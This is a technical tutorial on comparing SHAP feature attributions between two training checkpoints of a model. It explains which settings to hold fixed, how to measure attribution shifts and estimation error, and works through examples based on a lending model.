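# Comparing SHAP feature attributions across the stages of a model's training

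## SHAP values and what changes between checkpoints

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's output. For a single input, such as a loan application, it gives each feature a positive or negative number, called the feature's attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and treated the features as the players.

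Most people apply SHAP to a finished model, but developers usually also save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Computing SHAP values at several checkpoints is a way to follow which features the model uses as it learns. Two checkpoints may be one epoch (one pass through the training data) apart, or they may come from different training stages. A stage is a stretch of training with one objective and one data source. A language model typically goes through pretraining on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on judgements about which answers are better.

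SHAP can only divide up a single number, so the analyst has to choose one, called the explained output. It could be the log-odds of approval, a probability, or the loss on an example. The analyst also needs background data, which is a set of reference inputs. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in any feature it treats as absent with plausible values from the background data.

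### The Shapley formula

Number the features 1 to $d$, call the full set $N$, and let $S$ be any subset. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output, or base value. With all of them known, $v(N)$ is the actual output $f(x)$. The attribution of feature $j$ is then

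$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in expected output when feature $j$ is added to the known features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random ordering. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding $j$, over all orderings of the features.

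The smallest interesting case is a product of two features, a running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the input (1, 1) and a single background row (0, 0). The four values are $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=f(1,0)=0$, $v(\{2\})=f(0,1)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. Feature 1 contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, ½. Feature 2 also gets ½.

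If the background row is changed to (1, 0) and the model stays the same, the attributions change. Feature 1 already has its value of 1 in the background, so learning it doesn't change the output, and its attribution drops to 0. Feature 2 receives the full attribution of 1. Both sets of attributions are correct relative to their own backgrounds.

The example filled in the absent feature from the background without regard to the known one. Most SHAP software does the same, because the true conditional expectation is hard to estimate. This version is usually called "interventional" or "marginal", and the original definition "observational" or "conditional". The two agree when the features are independent. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed how they differ when features are correlated. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age,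 income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under the interventional version but some under the conditional one, because it correlates with features that the model does use. The interventional version is more natural for studying what a checkpoint has learned to use, but it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur in real data.

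### What an update does to the values

For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ the interventional formula collapses to

$$\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$ in the background data. The base value is $b+\sum_j\beta_j\mu_j$. (Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models has just $b$, which is right when the features have mean zero.)

Suppose a lender's model assesses applicants by income, in tens of thousands, and credit score, in hundreds. The background data has a mean income of 5 and a mean credit score of 7, and one applicant has an income of 4 and a credit score of 5. Between two checkpoints, training changes the coefficients, and the intercept adjusts to keep the average applicant's log-odds at zero.

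| Checkpoint | Income coefficient | Credit coefficient | Income attribution | Credit attribution | Log-odds of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Later | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The model gives the applicant the same score at both checkpoints, but the main reason for the rejection changes from income to credit score. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a change can harm an applicant. A lender tells an applicant that their salary was too low, the applicant earns more, and an updated model then rejects them because of their credit score.

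With the background fixed, the attribution shift for feature $j$ (the difference between two checkpoints' attributions on the same input) is the change in $\beta_j$ multiplied by $(x_j-\mu_j)$. An applicant whose income equals the background mean therefore gets an income attribution of zero at both checkpoints, no matter how much the income coefficient has changed. This makes inputs close to the background means poorly suited to detecting changes between checkpoints.

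Neural networks and tree ensembles have no such simple coefficients, but one useful fact carries over from the linear case. Shapley values are linear in the value function. So if the analyst explains checkpoints $f$ and $f'$ on the same input, with the same background data and the same rule for absent features,

$$\phi_j(f')-\phi_j(f)=\phi_j(f'-f)$$

The attribution shift for feature $j$ is itself a Shapley value, the feature's share of the difference between the two models. The shifts for all features add up to the change in the output for this input minus the change in the average output. In the lending example, the shifts are +0.4 and −0.4, which sum to zero because neither the score nor the average has changed. This identity holds for exact values, but sampling error can break it.

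Lundberg and Lee also proved that SHAP values have a property called consistency, which relates two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution cannot fall. But an attribution is an average over orderings of the features, so it can rise even if the feature's contribution shrinks in some of them. A higher SHAP value at the later checkpoint therefore does not show that the contribution grew in every ordering.

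### From one input to a ranking

To describe a checkpoint as a whole rather than its output for one input, analysts explain a fixed set of inputs, called the probe set, and average the absolute values of each feature's attributions. This average is the feature's global importance, and analysts use it to rank the features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues ranked 1,000 genes this way in a simulation where 40 of them determined the outcome, and counted how many of the 40 ranked near the top.

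Averaging absolute SHAP values discards their sign. If training changes a coefficient from 0.4 to −0.4, the feature now pushes every prediction the opposite way, but its global importance stays the same, so comparing checkpoints by their rankings alone can miss the reversal. Rankings can also exaggerate small changes. Two features with importances of 0.31 and 0.30 may trade places after an update that barely affected either.

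### Ways of computing attributions

The formula requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets of the features, which is about a thousand subsets for ten features and over a billion for thirty. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact computation is generally feasible only for models with structure that an algorithm can exploit. For other models, estimators can approximate the values.

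KernelSHAP works with any model. It samples subsets of features, evaluates the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Because the subsets are random, two runs on the same checkpoint give slightly different estimates.

TreeSHAP uses the branching of decision trees to reduce the time needed to compute exact values from exponential to polynomial, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain how its two variants differ. The interventional variant is exact for the background rows it receives. The path-dependent variant fills in absent features using the proportions of training examples that went down each branch. It involves no sampling, but it only approximates the conditional values.

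Expected gradients suits neural networks and other differentiable models. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, defined it as an average over background rows $x'$ and over random points on the straight line from $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_j\approx\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_j-x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

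Expected gradients approximates Shapley values by sampling, but it can converge to different values. For $f=x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with the background row (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, but expected gradients converges to ⅔ and ⅓. *GradientShap*, the implementation in the software library Captum, also adds random noise to the inputs and, according to its documentation, assumes independent features and a linear explanation model.

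A fourth option for neural networks, Deep SHAP, passes contributions backward through the layers. It is fast and needs no random subsets, but Sarpong and Commey classify it as a heuristic outside simple architectures.

Studies of attributions during training often use methods other than SHAP. Four of them recur:

- Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from one reference input, where SHAP averages over subsets of features. Expected gradients is its average over many references.
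- Gradient×input multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient at the input itself, so it measures local slope, uses no background data, and need not add up to the output when the model is nonlinear.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation sends the output score back through the network under rules that preserve the total from layer to layer, which makes the result depend on the chosen rules and on the architecture.
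- Occlusion replaces one feature or patch and records the change in output with everything else in place, so it measures one of the many contributions that SHAP averages.

For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero reference, SHAP and integrated gradients both give ½ to each feature. Gradient×input and occlusion both give 1 to each, so their attributions sum to twice the output. A shift measured with another method may therefore be in the same direction as the shift in SHAP values, but it does not measure that shift.

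### Four sources of change and two questions

Researchers use "stability" and "robustness" loosely when they write about explanations. Meyer and colleagues make a distinction that suits the comparison of checkpoints. They use "robustness" when the model is fixed and the input changes, and "stability" when the model changes. A study that adds noise to an image and measures how the attributions change is therefore about robustness, and it gives no direct evidence about the effects of training. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses "explanation shift" for a difference between the attributions on training data and on new data, with the model unchanged. An attribution shift between checkpoints is the reverse case, because the inputs stay fixed and the model changes.

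When two sets of SHAP values differ, the difference can come from four places:

1. The model. Training has changed the parameters and with them the function from inputs to output.
2. The data. The second set explains different inputs, such as this month's applicants in place of last month's.
3. The explanation settings. The background data, the rule for absent features, the explained output or the algorithm is different. If the lender's background mean for income slips from 5 to 4.5, the applicant's income attribution at the earlier checkpoint goes from −0.6 to −0.3 without any training at all.
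4. Estimation error. The algorithm happened to draw other subsets, background rows or points on the path.

Differences in SHAP values between checkpoints reflect learning only when they come from changes in the model itself. An analyst can remove differences caused by the inputs or settings by holding both fixed. Estimation error remains wherever the algorithm samples, and the analyst has to measure it.

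Two saved checkpoints are enough to show whether a particular model changed between them, provided that the shift is larger than the error in the estimates. To show that the new training objective caused the change, an analyst needs further runs, including some that train for just as long without that objective. The lender's model might have shifted weight from income to credit score under the old objective too, given the same number of extra training steps, and a run from another random seed might have shifted it elsewhere.

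## What to hold fixed when comparing two checkpoints

Before computing any SHAP values, an analyst has to choose which inputs to explain, which background data to use, which output and which class or token to explain, how to divide the input into features, and how to fill in absent features. Most of these choices have more than one reasonable answer, but each has to be the same for both checkpoints.

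### Probe set

The inputs are the easiest thing to keep constant. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) does this by defining "model-evolution drift" as the average change in one input's attributions from each checkpoint to the next, under a single explanation method. Inputs that neither checkpoint trained on are best, because the later checkpoint may have memorised some of its training examples, and attributions on those are a poor guide to how it treats new cases.

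A random sample represents the population but may contain few cases where a change in the model matters. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) drew 120 census records once, stratified by true label, and reused them in every condition. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) compared thousands of separately trained cancer classifiers and explained their predictions only for borderline patients. Within each split of the data, it used the same 200 held-out patients for every classifier, all of whom had a predicted probability between 0.45 and 0.55 from a reference random forest.

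The forest was not one of the models being compared, which avoids a selection effect. If an analyst chose the inputs on which the later checkpoint is most confident, that checkpoint's attributions would tend to look larger than the earlier one's, even if training had not made the model more confident on average.

### Background data

A different background can even reorder the features of an unchanged model. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_2$ and the input (1, 3):

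| Background means | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The more important feature is $x_2$ with the first background and $x_1$ with the second. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) similarly shows a linear model whose SHAP values change drastically when 100 random rows replace a background of zeros.

The SHAP background data can easily change by accident when the checkpoints come from different training stages. Suppose a lender trains a model on applicants from the whole country and then fine-tunes it on the customers of one branch, who have better credit scores. Code that takes its background from "the training set" will load national data for the first checkpoint and branch data for the second. A good credit score is well above the national average but close to the branch average, so its attribution shrinks,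 and credit score appears to lose importance even if fine-tuning didn't change the model.

For a linear model the two effects separate exactly. If the coefficient goes from $\beta_j$ to $\beta'_j$ and the background mean from $\mu_j$ to $\mu'_j$, the attribution changes by

$$\beta'_j(x_j-\mu'_j)-\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)=(\beta'_j-\beta_j)(x_j-\mu'_j)-\beta_j(\mu'_j-\mu_j)$$

The first term on the right comes from the model and the second from the background. In the table above, the coefficients are constant, so the second term, −1 × (2 − 0) = −2, accounts for the whole drop in $x_2$'s attribution from 3 to 1.

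Any background gives a valid comparison if both checkpoints use it, but the choice affects what the shift in attributions means. Data from the earlier stage measures the shift against the population the model saw first, and data from the later stage measures it against the population the model is now used on. A fixed reference, such as a row of zeros, is simple but may not resemble any real input. It's worth computing the shift with each stage's data to check whether the conclusion holds for both.

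The analyst should also reuse the same background rows rather than draw new ones from the same source. *RankingSHAP* (2024), which adapts SHAP to ranking models, compared three runs on an unchanged model. When the runs shared a background set, the standard deviation of the attributions kept falling, to below 0.003, as the number of samples grew, but it levelled off at a much higher value when each run drew its own set. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds also made both SHAP values and rankings more stable, and that features of middling importance had the least reliable ranks.

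Averaging rows can produce invalid values for categorical data. The average of several occupation codes can be a fraction, which the model's preprocessing would turn into a person with no occupation, so Patel used 40 real records instead.

### Explained output

For a classifier, the quantity SHAP explains is usually the log-odds, the probability or the loss. Users see probabilities, and decisions depend on them. But probabilities cannot go above 1, so they distort comparisons between checkpoints with different levels of confidence.

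Suppose that, from a baseline log-odds of 0, one feature adds 2 and another adds 1. The baseline probability is 0.5. The first feature alone raises it to 0.881, the second alone to 0.731, and both together to 0.953. Averaging over the two orders gives the first feature

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.881-0.5)+(0.953-0.731)\bigr]\approx0.301$$

and the second 0.151. Now let training double both contributions:

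| Checkpoint | Log-odds attributions | Probability attributions | Second feature's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 and 1 | 0.301 and 0.151 | 33% |
| Later | 4 and 2 | 0.299 and 0.198 | 40% |

In log-odds, the second feature accounts for a third of the total at both checkpoints. In probabilities, its share grows because the first feature can hardly raise the output any further. If both log-odds contributions kept growing in the same proportion, the probability shares would approach 50% each. A model that only becomes more confident during training can therefore appear to rely on its features more evenly.

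Log-odds avoid this distortion, though the doubling still appears in them as shifts of +2 and +1. To separate a change in confidence from a change in relative weight, the analyst can also report each attribution divided by the sum of the absolute attributions, as Patel did.

With more than two classes, many analysts explain the logit, the raw score for a class before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that if a network adds the same quantity $t(x)$ to every logit, the probabilities stay the same, but attributions for a single logit can change. Lerma and Lucas modified an image classifier so that $t$ depended on the top left corner of the image. Heatmaps for the logits then highlighted that corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not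 change.

Their heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, but the problem also applies to SHAP, because the attributions of $z_c+t$ are the attributions of the logit $z_c$ plus those of $t$. The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it has no gradient with respect to $t$, and two checkpoints could differ in $t$ while making identical predictions. Explaining the difference between two logits, or the logarithm of the probability, removes the problem because $t$ cancels. Bensmail notes that for a neural network, explanations of the logit and of the probability can have opposite signs.

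In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas found that gradients of the log-probability mostly gave the same heatmaps as gradients of the probability. This is unsurprising, because the two gradients differ only by a scale factor at a single input. The agreement may not carry over to SHAP, because SHAP evaluates the model at many inputs and the scale factor varies across them.

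Explaining the loss measures how much each feature makes the model more or less accurate, which suits questions about performance. It requires labels, and because training stages usually have different objectives, the analyst has to pick one loss and apply it to both checkpoints.

### Target class or token

Software often explains whichever class the model predicts, and that class can change between checkpoints when an input is near the decision boundary. Suppose the base value is zero at both checkpoints, and an applicant's income and credit score have attributions of +0.5 and −0.4 to the log-odds of approval at the earlier checkpoint, and +0.4 and −0.5 at the later one. The prediction changes from approval to rejection. If the software explains the predicted class, the later attributions are for the log-odds of rejection, so their signs flip to −0.4 and +0.5. The attributions then appear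 to have shifted by −0.9 and +0.9, when each actually shifted by −0.1.

The analyst can explain the model's output for the true label, a class chosen in advance, or the class that one of the checkpoints predicts, as long as the class is the same for both checkpoints. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) uses the class that the later model predicts. The true label suits questions about accuracy. A contrast between two named classes is better for finding out why the model now scores one higher than the other.

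Language models offer more choices of output to explain. Sarpong and Commey list the logit of a single token, the probability of a whole sequence, and summary measures such as whether the answer is correct. A pretrained checkpoint and its fine-tuned successor will usually write different answers to the same prompt, so attributions for each model's own answer explain different things. To avoid this, the analyst can give both models the same prompt and answer text, and explain the log-probability of one chosen token in that answer. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" works well.

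### Feature grouping

One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, so the 12 features in Patel's data became 106 columns, and occupation alone would have received 15 separate attributions. Top-k overlap calculated on columns is therefore a different measure from top-k overlap calculated on features.

An analyst can get one number for a group of columns by adding up their SHAP values or by treating the group as one player, and the two results can differ. For $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a background of zeros, each variable gets ⅓, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ together get ⅔. If they enter as a single player, that player and $x_3$ get ½ each. Adding up the values is convenient with existing software, while using a single player avoids impossible inputs, such as a person with two occupations. Text raises the same issue, because a tokeniser may split a word into several tokens. If the tokeniser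 changes between checkpoints, whole words are a safer unit.

Preprocessing also has to match. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine decisions, such as binning ages or choosing an encoding for race, can change which features SHAP ranks as important. Patel measured the effect on a single random forest with unchanged parameters. He replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, under six binning schemes, and explained the forest with KernelSHAP. The attribution of age changed by more than its sampling noise in all six. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in attribution with no change in predicted class, although the ranking of the features barely changed.

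Patel also proved that, for KernelSHAP, binning ages this way is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model on binned inputs against a binned background. Changing the preprocessing therefore changes both the inputs and the background, which should have stayed constant. The same can happen if a team recalculates bin edges or scaling factors between stages.

### The rule for absent features

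When features are correlated, attributions across the same training run can look very different depending on whether SHAP fills in absent features with the conditional rule or with the interventional rule, which ignores the known features.

Suppose salary and savings are normally distributed, on a standardised scale, with a correlation of 0.9. The earlier checkpoint outputs the salary, and the later checkpoint outputs the savings. One applicant has a value of 1 for both.

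| Rule | Earlier checkpoint (salary, savings) | Later checkpoint (salary, savings) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 |
| Conditional | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.55 | −0.1 and +0.1 |

Under the conditional rule, the expected salary given only this applicant's savings is 0.9, so savings receive credit even at a checkpoint that doesn't use them. As a result, the attributions shift only a tenth as much, even though the model has switched completely from one feature to the other.

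Whether interventional or conditional SHAP values are better depends on the purpose. Using a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues changed each applicant's features to the average, in order of their SHAP ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model did not use. In their gene simulation, the conditional ranking recovered more of the genes that determined the outcome, since a sparse model may use only one gene from a correlated group.

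People usually compare checkpoints to see which features the model uses, so the interventional rule fits better. The objection to this rule is that it generates unrealistic inputs, which *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) calls "off-manifold", and training does little to constrain a model on them. If salary and savings were always equal in real data, the two checkpoints above would make the same prediction for every real applicant, but the interventional attributions would still shift by −1 and +1.

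*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the conditional rule is harder to estimate, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the rule's results are highly sensitive to sparse data. An analyst who uses the rule should fit one model of how the features depend on each other and reuse it at every checkpoint.

The interventional rule is the sensible default for most comparisons. When important features are strongly correlated, it helps to run a second calculation with the conditional rule. Another option is to combine the correlated features into one player. Salary and savings combined get an attribution of 1 at both checkpoints under either rule.

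### The shift as an explanation of the difference

As noted earlier, the attribution shift is itself the SHAP explanation of the difference between the two checkpoints. The proof shows why the settings have to stay fixed. Let $q_S$ be the distribution of complete inputs that the rule generates when the features in $S$ are known. The value function for a model $f$ is then

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim q_S}\left[f(Z)\right]$$

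For an earlier checkpoint $f_A$ and a later checkpoint $f_B$, linearity of expectation gives

$$v_{f_B}(S)-v_{f_A}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim q_S}\left[f_B(Z)-f_A(Z)\right]=v_{f_B-f_A}(S)$$

This step requires $q_S$ to be the same for both checkpoints. It therefore fails if the input, the background or the rule changes, or if the rule depends on the model. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values of $v$, with weights that do not depend on the model, so the same relation holds for the attributions:

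$$\phi_j(f_B)-\phi_j(f_A)=\phi_j(f_B-f_A)$$

With $b$ as a random background row, the shifts therefore add up to

$$\sum_j\phi_j(f_B-f_A)=\bigl[f_B(x)-f_A(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f_B(b)-f_A(b)\bigr]$$

An analyst can pass $f_B-f_A$ to a model-agnostic explainer such as KernelSHAP to estimate the shift directly, which also guarantees that both checkpoints use the same random samples. The units of the shift depend on the explained output. A difference in log-odds is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and a difference in probabilities is in percentage points.

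The identity also implies that attribution shifts can miss a change in the model. If training raises every applicant's log-odds by 0.5, the change at the input equals the average change over the background, and every attribution shift is zero. The lender now approves more people, but only the base value changes in the SHAP output.

Under the interventional rule, a feature that has no effect on $f_B-f_A$ has a shift of exactly zero. So a nonzero shift that estimation error can't explain means the two checkpoints respond differently to that feature on at least some of the inputs SHAP generated. Under the conditional rule, a feature with no effect on $f_B-f_A$ can still have a nonzero shift, because correlated features share credit.

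Global importance involves absolute values, so it does not obey the identity. A feature's global importance can change by at most the mean absolute value of its shifts, and it may change by much less. When the coefficient reversed from 0.4 to −0.4, the feature's importance did not change, although its mean absolute shift was twice that importance. Computing the shift for each input before averaging preserves information about such reversals.

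Path-dependent TreeSHAP breaks the condition that the rule must not depend on the model, since it fills in absent features using the tree's own branches. Suppose two decision trees approve a loan only if income and credit score both pass a test, but one checks income first and the other checks credit score first. Half the training applicants pass each test, and 80% of those who pass one also pass the other. For an applicant who passes both, the income-first tree gives income 0.45 and credit score 0.15, and the other tree gives the reverse. The trees approve the same people, so $f_B-f_A$ is zero everywhere, yet the attributions shift by 0.30. Interventional TreeSHAP with a shared background gives a shift of zero.

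### Monitoring a deployed model

Companies often use SHAP to monitor models in production, where the model stays the same and the data may drift. Since $f_A=f_B$, the difference function is zero, so a checkpoint comparison should exclude all the changes that monitoring is designed to detect.

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor is a cloud service of this kind. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how it compares a deployed model's feature ranking on its training data with the ranking on recent inputs. Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be the features in their training order, $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ the same features in their new order, and $a(f)$ a feature's attribution score on the training data. The service calculates

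$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

and raises an alert if the result is below 0.9. An unchanged ranking scores 1. With three features whose training scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, swapping the top two gives about 0.91 and no alert, while reversing the whole order gives 0.81 and triggers one.

Mougan Navarro's work on explanation shift uses whole distributions of attributions instead of one ranking. He trains a second model to tell explanations of training data from explanations of new data. If this second model does better than chance, the new inputs interact with the monitored model differently than the training data did. The method needs no labels, so a company can run it before acting on any predictions.

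When a company retrains its model while its customers are also changing, a dashboard that plots each version's SHAP values on that month's data mixes the effects of the two changes. Running both versions on the same probe set avoids this. To explain a change in a particular customer's score, *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) divides the change by treating the model as one more player alongside the features. For example, if an applicant's income rises from 4 to 5 while its coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the income term drops from 2.4 to 1.0, a change of −1.4. The average coefficient times the increase in income, or +0.4, is attributed to the applicant's higher income, and the remaining −1.8 is attributed to the model.

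### Settings to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions from a single model. Adapted to two checkpoints, the settings to record are:

- the training step and stage of each checkpoint, with dropout and other training-time randomness switched off
- the identifiers of the probe inputs, how the analyst selected them, and whether either checkpoint trained on them
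- the preprocessing, including bin edges, scaling factors, the tokeniser and any prompt template
- the background rows, their number and their source
- the explained output and its scale
- the target class, or the target token with the exact text before it
- the feature groups, and whether the analyst added up SHAP values or treated each group as one player
- the rule for absent features and, for the conditional rule, the fitted model of how features depend on each other
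- the SHAP algorithm, software version, number of samples and random seeds
- any normalisation or absolute values applied before averaging
- both checkpoints' outputs on the probe inputs and their base values, so that a reader can check the sum of the shifts

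## Measuring a shift and the error in the SHAP estimates

Suppose the lender's model now has six features, and SHAP gives one rejected applicant these attributions to the log-odds of approval at two checkpoints:

| Feature | Earlier | Later | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.70 | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| Credit score | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Debt | +0.30 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Savings | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.01 |
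| Loan size | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Job tenure | +0.11 | +0.06 | −0.05 |

The largest shift is in debt, which used to help this applicant and now counts against them.

### Measures of agreement

Analysts often reduce such a comparison to a single number. The usual choices are:

- Spearman's rank correlation compares the features' positions when ordered by absolute attribution. If $r_j$ is the change in feature $j$'s rank, $\rho=1-6\sum_j r_j^2/[d(d^2-1)]$. Income and credit score swap places, and so do savings and loan size. Four features therefore move by one place, and $\rho=1-24/210=0.89$.
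- Kendall's rank correlation is the number of feature pairs that keep their order, minus the number that reverse it, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.
- Top-k overlap is the share of features that the two checkpoints have in common among their k highest-ranked. It is 100% for k = 3, but 75% for k = 4 and 0% for k = 1.
- Sign agreement is the share of features whose attribution keeps its sign, which is five out of six, or 83%. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines a stricter version that only counts features in both top-k sets. For k = 3 it gives two out of three.
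- Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching attributions, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Here it is 0.78.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares shares. Dividing each absolute attribution by their total gives shares $p_j$ and $q_j$, with average $m_j$. The divergence is $\frac12\sum_j p_j\log_2(p_j/m_j)+\frac12\sum_j q_j\log_2(q_j/m_j)$, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Here it is 0.022.

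These values are hard to judge without a chance level. One way to get it is to shuffle the later checkpoint's six values among the features and average the result over all possible shuffles.

| Measure | Result | Average after shuffling | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.89 | 0 | Signs, and changes of size that keep the order |
| Kendall | 0.73 | 0 | The same |
| Top-3 overlap | 100% | 50% | Signs, sizes and the order within the top three |
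| Sign agreement | 83% | 50% | Changes of size that keep the sign |
| Cosine similarity | 0.78 | 0.20 | The same change of scale in every feature |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.022 | 0.15 | Signs, and the same change of scale in every feature |

The sign reversal in debt's attribution hardly affects four of the six measures, because debt ranks third both times and the attribution's absolute value is similar. All six would show perfect agreement if training doubled every attribution, so it's best to report the shifts in their original units as well. The mean absolute shift here is 0.19.

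Spearman and Kendall also penalise the two swaps equally, even though income and credit score shifted by 0.20 and 0.30, and savings and loan size by only 0.01. Some analysts rank the signed values instead, which lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.60 in this example. A report should therefore state which version it uses.

Two random sets of $k$ features out of $d$ share $k^2/d$ features on average, so their expected top-$k$ overlap is $k/d$. For sets of ten features, that is 10% when there are 100 features in total and 50% when there are 20. With six features, the top three match perfectly by chance one time in 20.

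Cosine similarity has a much higher chance level for global importances than for signed attributions, because importances are never negative. Shuffling the absolute values from the example gives an average cosine similarity of 0.68. A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two checkpoints' global importances could therefore mean almost no relationship.

Rank correlation gives little information when there are few features. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP rankings across cell lines and time points in gene-expression data. Their models had at most two features, the expression level of a transcript and its percentile rank within the sample. They reported a "high" correlation between cell lines and a "moderate" one over time, but noted that with two features the correlation shows only whether their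 order was preserved. A single comparison gives either +1 or −1, and two random orders match half the time. With three features, Spearman's correlation can still only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

The size and order of attributions can also change separately. In Patel's binning experiment, the attribution of age changed by more than its sampling noise, but the median Spearman correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.979, and the median top-3 overlap was always 100%.

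Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the opposite pattern when they explained unchanged models repeatedly. They counted how often two runs differed by more than a baseline computed from randomly generated attributions or rankings. On the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the straight-line distance between attribution vectors almost never exceeded its baseline. The difference between the top-3 feature sets exceeded its baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. The baselines depend on modelling choices, so these percentages are a rough guide, but small errors clearly can reorder features whose attributions are close.

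### Sources of estimation error

Re-explanation variation is the difference between repeated SHAP estimates for the same checkpoint. With KernelSHAP, it comes mainly from randomly sampling feature subsets and background rows.

KernelSHAP chooses the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_{S}w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

subject to their sum being $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. If the sum covers every subset except the empty and full ones, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

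*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes a way to estimate the error that comes from sampling subsets at random. The method relies on the variance being inversely proportional to the number of subsets sampled. The standard error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many subsets.

How the algorithm picks the subsets matters too. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, proposed Leverage SHAP, which first picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets more often. To measure the errors, they trained tree models on eight datasets and used TreeSHAP's exact values as the ground truth. With a budget of ten evaluations of $v$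 per feature, the median errors on two of the datasets, as a percentage of the length of the true attribution vector, were:

| Estimator | Adult | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Basic KernelSHAP | 20% | 30% |
| KernelSHAP as optimised in the SHAP library | 7% | 13% |
| Leverage SHAP | 3% | 10% |

Across the eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's attributions had about half the squared error of those from the library's version, or about 30% less error before squaring.

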